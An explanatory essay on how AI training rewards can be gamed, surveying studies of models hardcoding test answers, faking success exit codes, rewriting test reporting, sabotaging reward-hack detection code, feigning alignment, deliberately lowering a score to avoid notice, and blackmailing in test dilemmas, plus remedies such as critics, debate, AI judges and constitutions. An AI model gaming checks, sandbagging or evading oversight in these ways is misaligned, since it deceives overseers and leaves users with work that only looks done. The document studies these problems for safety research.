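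Models' motives for cheating are less clear in ordinary use. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* notes that current models routinely write the expected test results into their programs, or play down problems in their work, to score well. It describes this misbehaviour as still "somewhat incoherent", which fits a collection of habits at least as well as a single aim.

### Why good behaviour on tests may not settle the matter

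A reward-seeking model that recognises a test of honesty will be honest during it. If the model always recognises tests, passing one gives no evidence about whether it is reward-seeking or aligned. If it fails to recognise one test case in ten and is dishonest in each of those, 20 independent cases will expose it 88% of the time. Tests that look like ordinary work are therefore more informative than tests a model can easily recognise.

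Developers can penalise a dishonest answer during training, but a reward-seeking model may learn only that graders check honesty in that kind of situation. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training against deception carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. The motive for sycophancy can also be unclear, since a model may flatter users from habit or because it expects them to click the thumbs-up button.

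### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Developers commonly try to correct a model's bad habit by training it on more varied tasks. If the coin had appeared in different places, running to the right would not have reliably earned reward. But variety may also help a model learn to seek reward.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several organisations, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

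A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model can earn reward in each environment either by a trick that works only there or by reasoning about what the grader checks, which works everywhere. At first it uses the trick in 1% of attempts and reasons about the grader in 0.01%. A round of training in one environment doubles the weight of both that environment's trick and reasoning about the grader, but only the second gain carries over to every other environment. The developer can run 20 rounds in total.

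| Environments | Rounds in each | Growth in weight of each trick | Growth in weight of reasoning about the grader | Which is more common at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | About 1,000,000 times | About 1,000,000 times | The trick, by 100 to 1 |
| 2 | 10 | About 1,000 times | About 1,000,000 times | Reasoning about the grader, by 10 to 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 times | About 1,000,000 times | Reasoning about the grader, by 2,600 to 1 |

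*Physics of RL*, a forum post with its own toy model, reaches a similar conclusion. Enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, however rare it is at the start. For each tenfold drop in its starting probability, the variety needed grows by about the same factor.

These models leave out another motivation, trying to do what the user wants. It also works in many environments, so varied training environments favour it too. Reward-seeking has an advantage over it only where graders reward something the user doesn't want, so the comparison depends on how often graders make mistakes, as in Cotra's argument.

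The example also assumes that what a model learns in one environment carries over fully to the others, but real models differ in how much they carry over. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers used about 750 programming problems and 26 ways to cheat on them. They found it harder than expected to get models to cheat through reinforcement learning, and suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry cheating over from one problem to another. When they trained on examples instead, GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily. Højmark's strongest result for a model trained to cheat also came from the GPT-OSS family.

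### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

A model that learns to cheat may learn something worse than a desire for reward. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming environments from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones where such cheating was possible.

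The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in tests that had nothing to do with passing programming tasks. It cooperated with people who had malicious plans, reasoned about harmful goals of its own and pretended to be better aligned than it was. When they asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

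Sabotaging the code would not have helped the model pass anything, so reward-seeking doesn't explain it well. A more likely explanation is that the model had learned from its pretraining texts to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and that rewarding it for cheating then made it more inclined to behave badly in general. If so, a faulty proxy can change a model's aims without making the model pursue the proxy.

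Three measures reduced the wider misbehaviour. The first was to prevent the cheating. The second was to make later safety training more varied, since training on ordinary chat made the model behave well in chat but left it misaligned when it worked as an agent. The third was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

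This last method, inoculation prompting, gives the model permission to cheat, so that rewarding it for cheating does not also teach it to disobey instructions. The model still learns how to cheat. Højmark and colleagues describe the method as a partial remedy, and cite later work in which it still led to unwanted behaviour in some situations.

MacDiarmid's group had told the model about the cheats, so their experiment doesn't show how often a model would discover them unaided. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested this with four small games, each with a loophole, and found that models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* suggests that the dangerous step is learning to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, because a model can then apply that lesson to any evaluator.

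### When the reasoning is visible

A model's motive can be hard to identify even when the model writes down its reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then deliberately handed in a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

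The model's reasoning shows that it lowered its score to avoid notice, but not why it was avoiding notice. It may have been trying to keep a good score that it would have lost if caught, or to avoid being retrained. It may also have been imitating how cheats hide what they have done in the texts it was first trained on.

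## Can better supervision close the gap?

Stopping training early or combining several reward models limits the damage from a faulty score, and penalizing agreement corrects one known fault. Other remedies try to improve the score itself. In the ulcer case, the score can be wrong because the experts are mistaken, the rater doesn't know what the experts know, or the reward model mispredicts the rater. Even training on a perfect score may produce a model that follows a habit or seeks reward. Each remedy addresses only some of these faults.

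### Replacing the rater with a program

For some tasks, developers need neither raters nor a reward model. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The part of Lean that does this is small enough for experts to inspect closely, and looking persuasive doesn't help a proof pass. Unless the checker has a fault, Lean accepts a proof only if the stated theorem follows from the axioms. The score therefore almost always matches the truth, and nobody has to trust the AI systems that wrote the proofs of VP ≠ VNP.

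The stated theorem may still differ from the intended one. Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, for example, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a formula that is correct on paper can mean something else in Lean. A careless statement may also contain assumptions that contradict each other, such as a number being both above 5 and below 3, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction. A model rewarded for accepted proofs would get full reward for proving such a theorem. Somebody has to read the statement and its definitions, though these are usually much shorter than the proof.

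Unit tests give a weaker guarantee. A unit test runs a program on one input and compares the output with the expected one. Suppose a model has to write a program that recognises leap years, and the tests use 2000, 2023 and 2024. A program that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 passes all three tests but gets 1900 wrong, as does one that stores the three expected answers and returns "yes" for every other year. Adding tests helps, because a program that is wrong on 5% of inputs passes 10 randomly chosen tests 60% of the time but passes 100 only 0.6% of the time. But real tests are seldom a random sample of what users will enter, and training favours errors that the tests miss.

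A model can also earn the reward without passing any tests. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes training on hard competition problems with at most ten tests each, where the reward depends mostly on the testing program's verdict. One trick ends the run early with the exit code that means success. Another adds a configuration file that changes how the testing program reports its results. The researchers checked by hand 400 submissions that their automatic rule had labelled as one of these two hacks, and found that all 400 labels were correct. The rule therefore raises few false alarms, but the check doesn't measure how many hacks the rule misses.

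Good software also has to be readable, secure and easy to maintain. In 2025 METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from real open-source projects. Its work passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but reviewers found that none of the passing work was ready to use without changes. The code often lacked documentation or adequate tests of its own. Current models are far better programmers, but testing a program's output still doesn't measure these qualities.

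### How often do models game their tests?

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three coding agents 154 hard programming problems and left the test files where the agents could read and edit them. Nine of the problems had faulty or ambiguous tests. Some tests accepted only one of several correct outputs, and others broke the rules stated in the problem. The table shows how often each agent wrote expected answers into its program or read them from the test file, which the researchers called hardcoding. It also shows how often each agent used a heuristic, such as always returning 0 for large inputs because 0 is usually right.

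| Agent | Hardcoding, 145 clear problems | Heuristics, 145 clear problems | Hardcoding, 9 faulty problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 44% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 20.7% | 33% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0% | 22% |

The last column represents only four, three and two programs, but other experiments had similar results. For *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini altered tests to contradict the written instructions, so only a cheating program could pass. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version, built from real software tasks. METR reported the same year that o3 cheated in 30% of its runs on a set of research tasks where it could see the scoring program, and in 0.7% of runs on a broader set. The cheating rate evidently depends on the task as much as on the model, and it is highest where honest work can't earn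 the reward.

The obvious defence is to hide some of the tests. Gabor and colleagues withheld 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. No hardcoded program passed all the tests for a clear problem, but three of Claude Code's heuristics did because the tests covered too few kinds of input. Using models to review the code worked better. On the clear problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed with the human reviewers every time, though the dataset contained only 12 confirmed cases.

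Gabor and colleagues also tested newer models, up to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no clear overall trend over time. Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less as they became more capable. But the benchmark stayed the same, so these models may have cheated less only because they had less need to, and they may still cheat on harder tasks.

Another way to count cheating is to plant loopholes. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) does this in text games and automatically records when an agent uses one. It reports a hack rate and a hack-free win rate, which is how often the agent wins when it doesn't cheat. The hack-free win rate can overstate an agent's ability because it excludes the games in which the agent cheated. Suppose an agent plays 60 easy games honestly and wins 54, then cheats in all 40 hard ones. Its hack-free win rate is 90%, but it has won only 54 of the 100 games honestly.

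Developers can also build tests for some alignment failures. In August 2026, Anthropic described automated researchers, built with Claude Opus 4.8, that each tried to fix one failure in another model. They searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and repeated the process to improve its scores on safety benchmarks. Anthropic argued that this work was comparatively safe to automate because benchmark scores, rather than fallible human judgment, determined whether a fix worked. This removes the rater's mistakes, but the automated researchers then optimize for the benchmark, so someone has to check that each fix also works in situations the benchmark doesn't cover.

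### Giving raters more help

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines scalable oversight as the problem of correctly rewarding intended behaviour even when people can't efficiently judge it. One approach keeps human raters and uses a model to flag what they would otherwise miss.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries. People who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws. McAleese and colleagues later trained a critic for code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). The critic caught more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that weren't there. Contractors who worked with the critic found about as many real bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer false ones.

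In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a more adversarial method in which two models argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose. If one model blamed stress for the ulcer, the other would cite trials in which antibiotics cured ulcers, and the rater would need to decide only whether those trials took place.

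The most encouraging trials used long reading passages like those Wen's evaluators struggled with. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people who knew the passage argue before judges who could see only the quotations the debaters chose. Judges picked the correct answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after questioning a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without the passage or a debate.

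Khan's group also found that judges reached the truth more often when debaters were more persuasive, whereas Wen's training had made a lone model more convincing without making it more accurate. One likely reason for the difference is that Khan's debaters each faced an opponent. Another is that Khan's software marked which quotations appeared in the passage, so an invented one was easy to catch.

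Results have not always been this good. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that a single round of arguments did not help people answer hard reading questions. All of these trials also used questions whose answers were in a text the debaters could quote, whereas a long scientific argument may contain a mistake that neither side can find. Debate reduces rating error but not expert error. In 1980, for example, neither debater would have known about the bacterium. The judge's verdict is also still a form of approval, so developers who trained debaters hard enough to win it would be optimising for whatever convinces judges.

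### Using a model as the judge

An AI judge can read a 5,000-token passage in seconds, so it avoids the time pressure that causes many rating errors. It can also do well when it can see the evidence, as it could with the hardcoded programs, but judging the promise of a research idea is harder.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Scores from other researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person agreed with the preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed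 60% of the time, and the other models' results could all be due to chance.

Researchers agreed with each other on only 53% of comparisons between proposals for the same question before they discussed them, counting judgements at every level of confidence. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only strongly confident judgements made after discussion. Recordings of the discussions showed that 17% of disagreements came from somebody misreading a proposal, which talking can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about how a technique would perform or how future AI would behave, and 21% from different views of what makes research valuable.

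The 77% figure also limits what a high score could mean. If the researcher who set the answer key and the one who checked it were equally reliable and made independent mistakes, they would agree 77% of the time when each was right about 87% of the time. A model with perfect judgement would then score only 87%, and a higher score would mean that it had learned some of the researchers' mistakes. The researchers' judgements were also not very deep. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* estimated that they had spent about 10 minutes on each proposal, which matches the schedule in the paper. The commenter also objected that the models had written out little reasoning and could not search the web.

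Some of the models' errors had nothing to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points, but this was tested on only 18 pairs.

Baig and colleagues also tested two models released after Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, and neither scored clearly above chance. The benchmark has only 92 pairs, so it could miss modest progress, but the results show no sign that models' judgement of this kind has improved along with their mathematics.

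Researchers can replace the experts' preferences with another measure, but it will have its own faults. The forum post *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes an earlier test that compared models' rankings of 38 papers with a ranking by how fast the papers gathered citations. That measure doesn't depend on the preferences of ten experts, but it rewards fashionable subjects and famous authors.

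When developers train a model against an AI judge, the judge's scores become the proxy. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing "what an AI grader will regard highly", which often isn't what the user meant. This is an impression from use, and it doesn't establish that training against AI judges caused the behavior.

### Training on written principles

Developers can also write down what they want instead of leaving a reward model to infer it from choices. Anthropic does this in a document it calls a constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why. In the original method, published in 2022, a model used a list of principles to criticise and revise its own answers, and a model also used them to choose between pairs of answers. Anthropic now also trains models on text that explains the constitution or portrays an AI that follows it.

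*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of training text by testing models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Before the extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things 22% of the time.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misconduct in the test |
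|---|---|---|
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with fuller ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The model behaved well in all the training examples, so the extra improvement must have come from something other than the actions. Kutasov and colleagues think it came from the stated reasons. In the advice examples, Claude had rewritten each reply to fit the constitution more closely, and when the researchers left out that step, misconduct rose to 19%. Choosing training examples by their scores from the preference model used in RLHF worked worse than removing the bad ones. The researchers believe the preference model was poor at assessing how an agent should behave in such a situation.

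How a model behaves outside a test matters more than a low score on it. Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test lowered the score but did not improve results on a separate automated audit, so it made misconduct harder to detect while leaving much of it in place. The model trained to give advice did best on that audit. In other experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of this material was about blackmail, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

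Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack when its training encourages it. They also found a gap between the beliefs a model attributed to Claude and those it gave as its own, which suggests that it had learned about Claude's character without fully adopting it. The tests cover a limited set of situations, and a model may behave well in them for reasons that don't apply elsewhere.

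More recently, Lindsey (2026) judges in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey leads research at Anthropic into what happens inside models, so this is a well-informed opinion about models trained with methods like Kutasov's. It is compatible with Kutasov's results, which showed that some training generalizes better than other training, but not that any of it generalizes everywhere.

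Reading a model's written reasoning may not reveal how broadly it applies its principles, either. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its thinking, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic's team is therefore putting more effort into methods for inspecting a model's internal activity.

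A constitution makes the developer's aims explicit, so people can criticise them, but it doesn't show that those aims are right. It also has to be interpreted, and when a model decides which answers fit the text, that model's interpretation becomes the proxy.

### Treating the score as evidence

The remedies so far improve the score and then have the system maximise it. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed instead that a system should treat its reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. Their method starts from the fact that designers write a reward with particular situations in mind. If the reward produces good behaviour in those situations, the designer has no reason to write a different one, whatever behaviour it would reward in others.

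Write V for how well the behaviour that a reward produced in training serves a possible goal. The method assumes that

P(reward | goal) ∝ exp(b × V),

where a larger b means a more careful designer and ∝ means "is proportional to". Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal:

P(goal | reward) ∝ P(reward | goal) × P(goal).

Suppose a developer rewards a racing boat for points, and on every training course the boat that collects the most points also finishes the race. The developer might care about points or about finishing. Both goals fit the training courses equally well, so if they were equally likely at first, they still are. But the goals conflict on a new course where the boat can collect points forever by going in circles instead of finishing.

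| Behaviour | Value if the goal is points | Value if the goal is finishing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going in circles | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Finishing the race | 6 | 10 | 8 |

A system that took the reward literally would go in circles. One that remained uncertain would finish, because finishing is fairly good on either view. This depends on how the values in the two columns compare. If circling were worth 100 on the first view, it would have the higher average and the boat would circle. Hadfield-Menell's group therefore had the system plan cautiously, giving weight to the worst case. In their simulations, the designer had never mentioned lava because the training maps had none, but the robot still avoided it.

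An assistance game extends the idea from a written reward to everything a person does. The person and the system share one goal, but only the person knows what it is, so the system gains by watching, asking and accepting correction. Suppose a system estimates that a planned action has a 60% chance of a gain of 10 units and a 40% chance of a loss of 10. Acting at once yields an average gain of 2. Giving a person with perfect judgement the chance to stop the action raises the average to 6, because the person would block it only if it were harmful.

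Until recently, researchers could solve such games only in very small worlds. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, where there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. With its help, people needed significantly fewer actions to finish their buildings. However, a misplaced block is easy to see and remove, and the people in the study knew what they were trying to build.

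The main objection is that the system needs an accurate model of how people make mistakes. If the person in the earlier example misjudged the action 40% of the time, deferring would be worth only 2, no more than acting at once. A system that overestimates people's errors will therefore ignore correction it should accept, while one that underestimates them will learn the wrong goal.

Suppose a chatbot assigns a 10% probability to an ulcer patient mainly wanting comfort and 90% to the patient wanting a cure. Patients who want comfort pick soothing but false answers 95% of the time, while those who want a cure pick them 60% of the time because they don't know the medical facts. The table shows the probability the chatbot assigns to the comfort goal after the patient has picked such answers, both when it uses these rates and when it wrongly uses 5% instead of 60% for patients who want a cure.

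| Soothing answers picked | With the correct error rate | With the wrong error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 15% | 68% |
| 2 | 22% | 98% |

If withholding medical facts from a patient who wants a cure is ten times as bad as withholding comfort from one who wants comfort, the chatbot should offer comfort only when it is more than 91% sure that the patient wants it. If the chatbot assumes the wrong error rate, it reaches that threshold after two choices, and more choices of the same kind make it more certain. An ordinary reward model also relies on an assumption about error, because the Bradley–Terry formula treats mistakes as random rather than as the result of a belief that many raters share.

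The system can't learn the error rate from the same choices alone. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that any behaviour fits many combinations of goals and mistakes, and that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't identify the right one. A patient who keeps choosing the answer that blames stress may want comfort or be misinformed. To find out which, somebody has to ask what the patient hopes to achieve, or tell the patient about the bacterium and see whether the choice changes.
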